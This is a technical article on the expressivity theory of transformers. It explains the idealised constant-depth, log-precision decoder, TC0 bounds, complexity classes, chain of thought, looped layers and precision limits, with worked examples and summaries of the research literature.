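# The idealised transformer of expressivity theory: constant depth, logarithmic precision and width, and strict causal masking

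## How a transformer is turned into a mathematical object

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all large language models. Given a stretch of text, it produces the next piece of text, and a chatbot writes its answer by repeating this step. Expressivity theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which problems such a network could solve if its weights were set perfectly. Whether training would find those weights is a separate question. But if no weights solve a problem, no amount of training will, so Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability.

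Expressivity theory takes its tools from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs. Those tools apply to exactly specified machines that accept inputs of any length. A deployed language model has a fixed size, rounds its arithmetic and generates text partly at random, so theorists work with an idealised transformer instead.

### One forward pass

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words in practice and symbols from a small finite alphabet in the theory. One layer is enough for the network to answer "yes" if a text, such as the three-token text 1 1 0, contains a 1 and "no" if it does not.

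The embedding step replaces each token with a vector, a list of D numbers. Here D = 4, the token 1 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and the token 0 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The first entry holds the bit, the second is a constant, and the last two start at 0 to leave room for results. Most transformers also add a vector that depends on the token's position, which is unnecessary here because the task doesn't depend on token order.

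Attention is the next step, and the only one that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of query i and key j, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Real models also divide by the square root of the key's dimension, a constant that the matrices can absorb. If the query matrix turns every token's vector into (1, 1, 0, 0) and the key is the vector itself, the last position's scores for the three tokens are 2, 2 and 1.

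A weighting function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and attention uses these weights to average the value vectors. In this example, each value vector holds its token's bit in the third entry. Softmax, the weighting function used in real models, gives weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the third entry of the average is 0.84. The layer adds this average to the vector at the last position, which becomes (0, 1, 0.84, 0).

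A feedforward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces negative entries with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. In the example, it computes max(0, ½ − third entry) and puts the result, here 0, into the fourth entry. A deeper network would repeat the attention and feedforward steps with new matrices. An output layer then uses the final vector at the last position to score every candidate for the next token. If the third entry is the score for "yes" and the fourth is the score for "no", "yes" scores 0.84 and "no" scores 0. On the text 0 0 0, the same weights give 0 to "yes" and ½ to "no".

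Researchers in this field work mainly by writing weights by hand in this way. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for doing so. One recipe implements any true-or-false function of m bits in a single feedforward network by listing all 2^m possible inputs. The example leaves out two parts of real layers: multiple attention heads working in parallel, and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size and is useful in constructions.

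A forward pass yields one token. To get more, the surrounding program appends that token to the text and runs the same network again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write f for the function from a text to its next token and define the loop as

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins two strings. Suppose the question about 1 1 0 is now whether the number of 1s is odd, and a different network keeps a running answer:

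- f⁰: 1 1 0
- f¹: 1 1 0 odd
- f²: 1 1 0 odd even
- f³: 1 1 0 odd even even

Each pass only has to combine the latest word with one digit of the input. The three added words are a chain of thought, so n = 3, t = 3 and N = 6. In a decoder, the GPT-style transformer that this theory mostly concerns, each position can attend only to earlier ones (causal masking), so the vectors at earlier positions don't change as the text grows. In the theory, the model always picks the highest-scoring next token, so each input has a single output, whereas deployed systems often pick at random from the high-scoring candidates.

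### Three kinds of attention

For scores s₁, …, sᵢ, softmax gives position j the weight exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ)). Softmax is awkward to program because no weight is ever exactly zero. Suppose the example network reads a text of one 1 and nine 0s. The 1 has a score of 2 and each 0 has a score of 1, so the weight on the 1 is only 0.23. "Yes" then gets 0.23 and "no" gets 0.27, which is the wrong answer. With a larger gap between the scores, the network could handle longer texts, but for any fixed gap, a long enough text makes the weight on the 1 too small again.

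Saturated attention removes the problem by sharing the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and giving the rest nothing. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 produce weights of ½, ½ and 0. The example network is then correct at every length, because the average is exactly 1 whenever the text contains a 1. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) defines this kind of attention as the limit of softmax when all scores are divided by a number τ, called the temperature, and τ shrinks to zero. At τ = 0.1, the softmax weights for 2, 2 and 1 are 0.49999, 0.49999 and 0.00002. Strobl and colleagues call it average-hard attention and note that earlier papers called it "hard" or "saturated". They also cite an argument that it approximates how trained transformers behave.

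Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one position, so it needs a rule for ties. Under the leftmost rule, which *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) adopts, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas a rightmost rule would give 0, 1 and 0.

The treatment of ties affects what a transformer can compute. Suppose all three tokens in 1 1 0 have equal scores. Saturated attention returns ⅔, the share of 1s, which a feedforward network can compare with ½ to check whether 1s are in the majority. Unique hard attention returns a single bit instead of an average, so it cannot count this way. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reviews results showing that transformers with leftmost attention stay within a small class of problems, AC0, even with unlimited precision, while saturated attention goes beyond it.

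### Recognising a language

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols. The set of strings for which the answer is yes is called a language. PARITY, for instance, is the language of all bit strings with an odd number of 1s. A transformer recognises a language if it gives the right answer on every string, so a single wrong answer is a failure. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the network accepts a string when the token it produces after t(n) steps is a designated "accept" symbol. Other authors have the network output a probability and count ½ or more as acceptance.

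"Every string" includes strings of every length, because a length limit would remove the distinction between easy and hard problems. If inputs had at most 50 bits, there would be about two quadrillion of them, and a finite table listing the right answer for each would solve any problem, however hard. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) accordingly uses the word "memorized" for what a transformer does with a Turing machine whose inputs have bounded length.

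The natural objection to allowing inputs of any length is that real models have a maximum length. Strobl and colleagues reply that this maximum keeps growing (their example in 2023 was GPT-4 Turbo, with 128,000 tokens) and that some theoretical limits appear at modest lengths. For the second point they cite PARITY, which transformers failed to learn in experiments on strings of 2 to 50 bits. This evidence is weak because the same survey includes a softmax transformer, built by Chiang and Cholak, that recognises PARITY, so the failure may lie in training rather than in what the weights can express. The growth of context lengths is the better argument, but we cannot tell from a theorem about unbounded lengths how long a text must be before the limit takes effect.

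### Complexity classes

A Turing machine is the standard model of a step-by-step computer. It has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes, each an endless row of cells with a head over one cell. At each step, a fixed table maps the current state and the symbols under the heads to a new state, the symbols to write and a direction for each head. Time is the number of steps, and space is the number of cells used on the work tapes, excluding the read-only input tape. TIME(t(n)) is the class of languages that some Turing machine decides in O(t(n)) steps on inputs of length n, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". SPACE(s(n)) is defined the same way, but with a bound of O(s(n)) on space instead of time.

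Circuits model parallel computation. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to time when all gates at the same level operate at once. A transformer has much the same structure, since all positions within a layer are computed in parallel and only the layers run in sequence. For this reason Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, prefer circuit classes to the older hierarchy of grammars as a measure of what transformers can do.

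| Class | What solves its problems | A typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Does the string contain a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Are more than half the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth O(log n) and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | Does a given sequence of reshufflings of five objects restore their original order? |
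| logspace | Turing machines with O(log n) cells of work space | Does a path join two given points of a network of two-way links? |
| P | Turing machines that stop after a polynomial number of steps | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

A logspace machine can keep track of a fixed number of positions in its input, but it doesn't have enough memory to copy the input. Storing one position in a text of a million tokens, for example, takes 20 bits.

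The problems listed for NC1, logspace and P are complete for their classes: a cheap translation turns every other problem in the class into them. If a constant-depth circuit of the TC0 kind could handle the five-object reshufflings, for example, it could handle all of NC1. The classes nest as follows:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ logspace ⊆ P

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. The others are widely believed to be strict, but no one has proved it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Many theorems about transformers therefore come with a condition such as "unless TC0 = NC1". Another class, NL, sits between logspace and P, and its typical problem is finding a path through a network of one-way links.

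Upper and lower bounds relate transformers to these classes. An upper bound means that transformers of a given kind can solve only problems in a certain class. It is usually proved by showing how circuits or a Turing machine can simulate any such transformer. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with logarithmic precision and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. A lower bound means that transformers can solve every problem in a class, and is usually proved by giving the weights explicitly.

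An upper bound is more convincing when it holds for a more general model. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* allows the scoring function and the feedforward step to be any functions computable in O(log n) space, so real networks with O(log n)-bit numbers are a special case. A construction that proves a lower bound is more convincing if it uses only ordinary features, because one that relies on an unusual feature shows little about networks without it. In their chain-of-thought paper, Merrill and Sabharwal assume saturated attention, a strict form of masking and a modified normalisation step for their constructions, but their upper bounds hold with or without these.

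### Uniformity

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Such a family can recognise some languages that no algorithm can. For example, if all Turing machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one such language consists of the strings of n ones for which machine n eventually halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts, so no algorithm recognises this language. A family of small circuits recognises it as follows. If machine n halts, the circuit for length n is a single AND gate over all its inputs, and if machine n never halts, the circuit always outputs 0. For each n, one of these two circuits is correct, so the family exists, and it lies in AC0.

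The answers are built into the infinite list of circuits rather than computed by the gates, and no algorithm could generate that list. Uniformity rules this out by requiring one simple algorithm to build the circuit for every input length n. A common choice is a Turing machine that receives n and prints the circuit using O(log n) space. The chain of classes above holds for uniform circuits. Without uniformity, AC0 contains an undecidable problem, so it is not contained in P.

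Transformers have the same loophole if each input length may have its own network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows this and shows that transformers with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the non-uniform version of P. P/poly includes the halting language just described. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths and get exactly P, so only their theorem is about something a programmer could build.

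Milder kinds of dependence on length fall in between. Strobl and colleagues note that position vectors that depend on n are common. They consider weights that depend on n a stronger assumption, and a width that depends on n stronger still, since the number of weights then grows too. Yang and colleagues accept such dependence if the weights and position vectors are easy to compute, and suggest requiring that those for texts of up to N tokens be computable in time polynomial in log N.

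### The idealised model

> **Definition.** An *idealised transformer* is a decoder that maps a text x to a next token f(x). For an input of n tokens and t reasoning tokens, let N = n + t. The number of layers and the number of attention heads are the same for every N. Every number in the network has at most b = O(log N) bits, and every token's vector has at most D = O(log N) entries. Attention is saturated, and position i gives weight only to positions before i. One simple algorithm produces the network for every N. The transformer recognises a language if, for every input, when x starts as the input and f(x) is appended to it t times, the last token is "accept" exactly when the input belongs to the language.

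As before, the logarithms appear because log N bits are enough to identify one of N positions. O(log N) is an upper bound, so the definition also covers networks with constant precision or constant width, and much of the literature holds one of them constant. Merrill and Sabharwal fix the width and allow c · log(n + t) bits of precision for some constant c. Li and colleagues' main theorem uses a constant number of bits and a width of O(log n). Another of their theorems, which compares logarithmic with polynomial width, lets precision grow logarithmically as well.

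Other works don't use this definition. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces constant depth with logarithmic depth. Its networks also have logarithmic width, and the numbers passed between layers take only three values. Definitions vary so much that *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a table to compare published simulations of Turing machines, with separate columns for precision, width, depth, the context window required and the reasoning tokens used per machine step. Terms vary too. Kolaitis and Sengupta use "width" to mean the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the precision, while most other authors use it to mean the embedding dimension alone.

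## Constant depth and the limits of a single forward pass

A deployed language model applies the same stack of layers to every text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 80 layers whether the input is one line or a book. The depth of the idealised transformer likewise stays constant as the input length n grows.

Designers can speed up training by keeping the stack of layers short. The full training text is available from the start, so a transformer can process all the tokens in parallel and only the layers have to run in sequence. With enough processors, the time for a pass depends mostly on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the text. A recurrent network carries a state from one token to the next, so it needs n sequential steps for a text of n tokens.

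In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal argue that the parallelism behind this speed also limits expressivity. TC0 contains, roughly, the problems that enough parallel processors can solve in constant time, which helps explain why a network designed for parallel hardware falls within it. They suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. They prove the TC0 bound for the idealised transformer, but are open that the general claim is speculative. They also mention that the limits might instead help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can represent, though they have no evidence for this.

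### Why a forward pass fits in TC0

The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal write an attention head as

aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ,  where Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ).

Here hⱼ is the whole vector at position j, stored in c log n bits for some constant c. For softmax attention, the scoring function s is the exponential of the usual dot product. A function f, which covers the feedforward network and normalisation, then combines the outputs of the heads with the old vector. Every operation in a layer is therefore either a function of a few short bit strings or a sum over n positions.

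A circuit can compute any function of c log n bits, however complicated, by implementing a lookup table. The function has 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so its truth table has n^c rows. The circuit has one AND gate per row, which outputs 1 exactly when the input matches that row. Each output bit has an OR gate over the rows in which that bit is 1. With NOT gates on the inputs, the depth is 3, and for m output bits the size is at most n^c + c log n + m. This construction relies on logarithmic precision, because a table for √n bits would have 2^√n rows, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

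A polynomial size can still be very large. If n = 1,024 and c = 2, each string has 20 bits. The weighted term inside the sum depends on three such strings, so its table has 2^60 rows, about a billion billion. The theorem limits what transformers can compute, but its construction is not a practical way to run one.

The n terms in each sum together have far too many bits for a table, so the proof needs gates that count. A circuit can count the 1s among n bits by using n threshold gates side by side to test whether there are at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n. AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this in constant depth. Adding whole numbers also involves carries, but a standard threshold circuit adds n numbers of n bits each in constant depth.

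Transformers use floating-point numbers of the form m · 2^e, so the proof scales each one up to an integer, adds the integers exactly, and truncates the result to its leading bits. Logarithmic precision is needed again here to keep the integers to polynomial length, since scaling by 2^e can make an integer as many bits long as the value of the largest exponent, and an exponent with O(log n) bits has a value at most polynomial in n. With p = c log n bits, truncation changes a number by a factor of at most 1 ± 2^(−p/2+2).

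Division needs no special treatment. After rounding, Zᵢ is another short string, so a lookup table can divide by it. (Threshold circuits can also divide long numbers in constant depth, which matters for proofs with higher precision.) If d⊕ is the depth of the adding circuit, one layer becomes:

| Part of the layer | Circuit | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores s(hᵢ, hⱼ) for all pairs of positions | Lookup tables | 3 |
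| The totals Zᵢ | Adding circuits | d⊕ |
| The weighted terms | Lookup tables | 3 |
| The sums aᵢ | Adding circuits | d⊕ |
| The combining function f | Lookup tables | 3 |

The embedding step needs another lookup table, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For 32 layers, that is 291 + 64d⊕. The proof uses the assumption that d is constant only here, to show that the circuit's depth doesn't depend on n.

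So far the argument only shows that a circuit exists for each n. Uniformity also requires a logspace machine that prints the circuit. The machine keeps counters for the current layer, position and gate, and it pads all circuits of the same kind to the same size so it can calculate gate numbers by arithmetic. To print a lookup table, it steps through the rows and computes the function on each one. This step uses the assumption that s, f and the embedding are computable in O(log n) space.

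The proof does not depend on the type of attention, and masking only removes terms from the sums. It does depend on width, because it packs a token's whole vector into c log n bits, whereas the idealised transformer allows O(log n) entries of O(log n) bits each. A table for that many bits would have n^(O(log n)) rows, which is too many. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the theorem to any width polynomial in n, provided that a logspace machine can compute the weights. It no longer allows s and f to be arbitrary functions, and instead uses the fact that matrix multiplication consists of many products of two short numbers followed by a sum.

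A matching construction shows that constant-depth transformers can carry out any TC0 computation that the prompt spells out. For every d, Merrill and Sabharwal build a transformer with 2d layers that reads a description of any threshold circuit of depth d, along with the circuit's input, and returns the circuit's output. It uses two layers for each level of the circuit. In the first, every token that names an argument of a gate attends to that argument and copies its value. In the second, each gate attends equally to its own arguments, computes the fraction that are 1, and compares it with the gate's threshold. The construction leaves open whether constant-depth transformers can carry out these computations without a description of the circuit in the prompt.

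### What lies beyond a single pass

If a problem is complete for a class larger than TC0, no constant-depth, log-precision transformer can solve it in one forward pass. For most problems this argument is applied to, researchers have conjectured but not proved that the class is larger than TC0.

| Problem | Complete for | Out of reach if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composing permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
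| Finding whether a path joins two points of a two-way network | logspace | TC0 ≠ logspace |
| Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Solving linear equations in non-negative unknowns | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal | PSPACE | No conjecture needed |

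Because the classes nest, a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would establish all the other inequalities too. The first row is therefore the strongest claim, and it is also the closest to everyday reasoning. Suppose a text describes five cups and a long series of swaps, and the network must work out where each cup ends up. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. With four cups or fewer, a more elaborate kind of counting works in constant depth, but no one knows a constant-depth method for five.

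Merrill and Sabharwal describe the linear equations problem as finding x such that Ax = b, but the version that is complete for P also requires x to be non-negative. Without that condition, circuits of depth O((log n)²) can solve it. The idealised transformer still cannot if TC0 ≠ logspace, because path-finding reduces to solving Ax = b. The reduction assigns each link of the network an unknown flow, which may be negative, and requires that one unit leaves the starting point, one unit arrives at the destination, and no flow builds up anywhere else. These equations have a solution exactly when a path exists.

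The result in the last row is unconditional. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and a classical theorem shows that it is strictly larger than logspace, the class solvable with logarithmic memory. Since uniform TC0 lies inside logspace, no constant-depth transformer solves the general planning problem in one pass. This is a weak limit, since few people would expect a single pass to solve that problem.

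As with other theorems about unbounded lengths, none of this rules out a transformer that handles five cups perfectly well for 50 swaps.

### Are the separations still open?

The conjectures in the table remained unproved at the start of December 2026, although AI systems had settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn. Lance Fortnow's list of OpenAI's results as of October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. They include the result that randomness adds no power to logspace machines, but no separation of TC0 from NC1.

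The closest result to a breakthrough came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns circuits that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than circuits that operate on bits. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof therefore gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would settle only the fifth row of the table, because TC0 could still equal P.

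The conditions matter because a trusted conjecture can fail. The two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. None of the limits in the table depends on the refuted hypothesis.

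### A depth limit without a conjecture

In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on transformers directly, without relying on these conjectures. Their task is function composition, in which the input lists k functions as tables, along with a starting value, and the network must apply the functions one after another. The question "who is the landlord of the teacher of Ann's brother?" has this form, with k = 3.

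"Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer" (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves that for every constant k, a decoder with k layers can compose k functions only if its width grows polynomially with the input length n, though a far smaller width is enough with one more layer. A k-layer decoder of logarithmic width and precision therefore cannot compose k functions on long enough inputs, whatever its weights are.

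The theorem does not show that any problem is beyond all constant-depth transformers, since for each k a slightly deeper network succeeds. It also depends on causal masking. A similar limit would be much harder to prove for an encoder, where every position can attend to every other. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that such a proof would imply new lower bounds for a family of constant-depth circuits, which would be a technical breakthrough.

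### Recognising regular languages with log n layers

Transformers can go beyond TC0 if their depth grows even slightly with input length. A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads the string once, updating its state at each token. The five-cup problem is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders of the cups. The automaton takes n steps to read a string of n tokens from left to right.

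The network can do this faster because each token acts as a function from states to states, and functions can be composed in any grouping. For eight tokens, the network first composes tokens 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 in parallel. It then joins these pairs into two blocks of four, and the two blocks into one of eight. This binary tree takes three rounds instead of seven steps, and about log₂ n rounds for n tokens. An automaton with q states has at most q^q such functions, however long the input is, so a feedforward network of fixed size can store the composition table. For five cups, the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

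Merrill and Sabharwal implement the tree as a transformer in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. At the start, every token is active and holds a function. In each round, each active token attends to the previous active token, retrieves that token's function and composes it with its own. Every second active token then becomes inactive, so after r rounds each remaining active token holds the composition of the functions from a block of 2^r tokens. A marker at the end of the text collects the unpaired blocks.

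The difficult part is determining whether a token should drop out. The token counts the active tokens up to its own position and checks whether the count is even, using a division with remainder that takes seven layers. The full construction repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, adds nine layers at the end, and uses the same weights for every input length. An earlier tree construction by Liu and colleagues (2023) needed different weights for each length, special position vectors, and a network without residual connections (the additions that carry each vector forward to the next layer).

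If each layer can have its own weights, the designer can build the schedule of active tokens into them, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. Solving this formula for n gives a string length that a model of fixed depth can handle. With suitable weights, a 32-layer model can recognise any given regular language on strings of up to 64 tokens, and an 80-layer model can do so on strings of up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are the values without the formula's rounding up. These lengths are guaranteed, but a better construction might handle longer strings at the same depth.

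The same paper shows how a transformer can solve graph connectivity by repeatedly doubling path lengths. Two points are joined by a path of at most 2^(r+1) links exactly when some midpoint is joined to each of them by a path of at most 2^r links, so the network can find longer paths from the shorter ones it has already found. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph with n points, so 32 layers suffice for 128 points and 80 for 2.1 billion.

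Merrill and Sabharwal call the 80-layer limits practically unbounded. That is fair for strings, but for graphs the length of the input also matters, because the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space. This is about two million tokens for a graph with 128 points and about 10^28 for one with 2.1 billion. The construction also uses some attention heads without causal masking, whereas a standard decoder masks all of its heads.

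Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. A constant-depth transformer of polynomial width can solve only problems in TC0, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, solving the five-cup problem at constant depth requires a width that grows faster than any polynomial.

### Do trained transformers need that depth?

Merrill and Sabharwal tested these predictions on a close relative of the five-cup problem. The input is a sequence of permutations drawn from the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are those made up of an even number of swaps. At each token, the model must output the composition of all the permutations so far. The problem remains complete for NC1 when restricted to even permutations.

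They trained ordinary transformers, without repeated blocks, on 100 million sequences. In one series, the models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. In the other, they had 6 layers and widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Training on long sequences from the start failed, so they began with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length, up to 128 in some runs and 512 in others. For each model they recorded n*, the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best result for each combination of depth and width.

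The depth series fits the line

depth = 4.8 log₂ n* − 15.8, with r² = 0.93,

and the width series fits

n* = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7, with r² = 0.98.

According to these fits, adding about five layers doubles the length a model can handle, while doubling the width adds only about seven tokens. A 24-layer model of width 512 reaches a length of roughly 310. A 6-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to reach the same length under the second formula, although this extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

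The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the theoretical 4 for networks with separate weights in each layer, and below the 8 for a repeated block. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the models learned a construction about as efficient as theirs. The slope alone is weak evidence for that, because any method that doubles its reach every few layers would produce a similar line, and Merrill and Sabharwal did not check the networks' internal computations for a tree.

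For 24 layers, the formula 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 guarantees only 16 tokens, about a twentieth of the length the trained models handled. Some of the gap may come from the looser standard of 95% accuracy applied to the trained models, but the gap still suggests that the hand-built network uses more layers than it needs.

The data also have weaknesses. The width series has only four points, all at one depth. The 24-layer models had eight training runs, while most other depths had three or five, so taking the best run favours the deepest models. But the main contrast between depth and width is far too large to be due to these weaknesses.

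### Looping a block of layers

A model could get more depth by looping, which means running the same block of layers several times in a forward pass. The number of weights stays fixed while the depth grows with the input's length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles log₂ n, from about 10 to about 20, so looping log n times adds little time even on long texts.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which problems a looped transformer can solve with logarithmic precision and a polynomial number of blank tokens. With about (log N)^k loops, it solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which are those solvable by polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth O((log N)^k). About log N loops therefore take the network from TC⁰ to TC¹, which contains NC¹ and logspace and so includes both the five cups and path-finding.

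This makes the parallelism tradeoff less severe than the theorem about constant depth suggests. A network with log n loops is still highly parallel, and several of the limits in the table no longer apply to it, though it needs a few dozen more sequential steps. But the union of the classes TCᵏ for all k is called NC, and most complexity theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, (log n)^k loops are not enough, for any constant k, to solve the problems that are complete for P, such as deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string.

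## How many bits of precision each number needs

In the TC0 proof, numbers can have at most O(log N) bits, because more would make the lookup tables too large. The algorithms that theorists build into transformers need at least about log N bits.

Some of these bits go into naming positions. To fetch a value from one particular token, attention needs a query that matches that token's key and no other, and b bits can distinguish at most 2^b tokens. (A vector can also spread these bits over several entries, at the cost of width.)

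An attention head that scores all N tokens equally gives each a weight of 1/N. With a fixed number of binary digits after the point, 1/N rounds to zero once N is large enough. Floating-point numbers can represent much smaller weights because they have an exponent. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that p-bit floating-point numbers allow at most 2^(2^p) non-zero weights, so uniform attention needs only about log log N bits to keep its weights above zero. By the paper's formula, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can spread attention over 2^134 tokens, float16 over 2^26 (about 67 million), and an 8-bit format over 2,048. But if a construction uses the weight to compute a token's position, it must also distinguish 1/N from 1/(N + 1). These differ by one part in N + 1, so even a floating-point number needs about log₂ N significant bits.

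Sums over positions have the same requirement, since a count of the 1s among n bits can take n + 1 different values. Suppose a text has 1,000 bits and the network must decide whether more than half are 1s. Uniform attention returns the average, which is 0.500 for 500 ones and 0.501 for 501. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant bits, the next number after 0.5 is 0.50390625, so 0.501 rounds to 0.5. Every later layer receives the same number for both texts, although the right answers differ. With ten binary digits after the point, the averages become 512/1,024 and 513/1,024, and a feedforward network can distinguish them. For n bits the averages differ by 1/n, so about log₂ n binary digits are enough.

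In their chain-of-thought paper, Merrill and Sabharwal set the precision at c log(n + t) rather than c log n, because the network attends to the t tokens it has generated as well as the n input tokens. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and then writes a million, ten bits are enough to index the input, but indexing the generated tokens as well takes 20. When t is at most n^k, log₂(n + t) is at most k log₂ n + 1, so a larger constant c covers the difference, but the difference matters for much longer chains. With t = 2ⁿ, the formula allows about cn bits, enough for a single number to hold the entire input.

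In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, the network keeps the same weights for every input length, and only the precision of its arithmetic increases as the input grows, much as one can evaluate the same formula to more decimal places.

### Constant precision

Deployed models don't gain bits as their context grows, so constant precision is in that respect more realistic than logarithmic precision. Li and colleagues assume constant precision and round after every operation, as computers do. They prove that a constant-depth transformer under these assumptions can solve only problems in AC0 in a single pass, even if its width is polynomial. It therefore can't compute majority or PARITY in a single pass, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

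With so few bits, any operation on two numbers can be done with a lookup table of constant size, so the main task left in the proof is handling long sums. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 because the next representable number is 258, so a network that counts by adding ones can't get past 256.

To show that something similar happens in every format, Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a finite automaton that reads one number at a time. Rounded addition preserves order, so if x ≥ x′, then x + y is at least x′ + y after rounding. If adding y raises the total from x to some larger x′, adding y again gives at least x′. The total can rise further or stall, but it cannot return to x. The same argument works for any repeated block of numbers. An automaton for PARITY needs such a return, since each 1 has to undo the previous one. By a classical theorem, all automata without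 such cycles are in AC0.

The AC0 bound still holds if the transformer generates O(log n) reasoning tokens, because there are only polynomially many chains of that length and a circuit can check them all in parallel. Conversely, Li and colleagues show that transformers of polynomial width can compute every function in AC0 if each input length may have its own network.

### A logic that can only look back

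With constant width as well, transformers can do much less. Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that such transformers, with softmax attention, strict causal masking and no position vectors, recognise exactly the languages definable in a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "past", written ◇.

A formula in this logic is true or false at each position of a string. The formula a is true wherever the symbol is an a. The formula ◇ψ is true at a position if ψ is true at some strictly earlier position. The words "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meaning, and a string belongs to the language if the formula is true just after its last symbol. For example:

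- ◇a: the string contains an a.
- ◇(a and ◇a): it contains at least two a's.
- ◇(b and ◇a): it contains an a and, somewhere later, a b.
- ◇(b and not ◇true): it begins with b, since some b has nothing before it.

No formula expresses "ends in b", a limit that *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also notes. Li and Cotterell explain such gaps with automata. A regular language has a formula exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The automaton for "begins with b" meets this condition because it enters an accepting or rejecting state at the first symbol and stays there, whereas the one for "ends in b" has to move back and forth between accepting and rejecting states as it reads.

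This gap exists partly because Li and Cotterell add an end marker to the string and read the network's answer there. A network that answered at the last real symbol could check directly whether that symbol is a b, because each position keeps its own token's vector.

Constant precision makes even ◇ difficult to build. Only a bounded number of softmax weights can be non-zero, so a head that attends equally to all earlier a's outputs zero both when there are none and when there are too many. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The table shows their example for ◇ψ, in which the weights become zero when a head attends to more than one token.

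| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ψ is true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head: ψ is true earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
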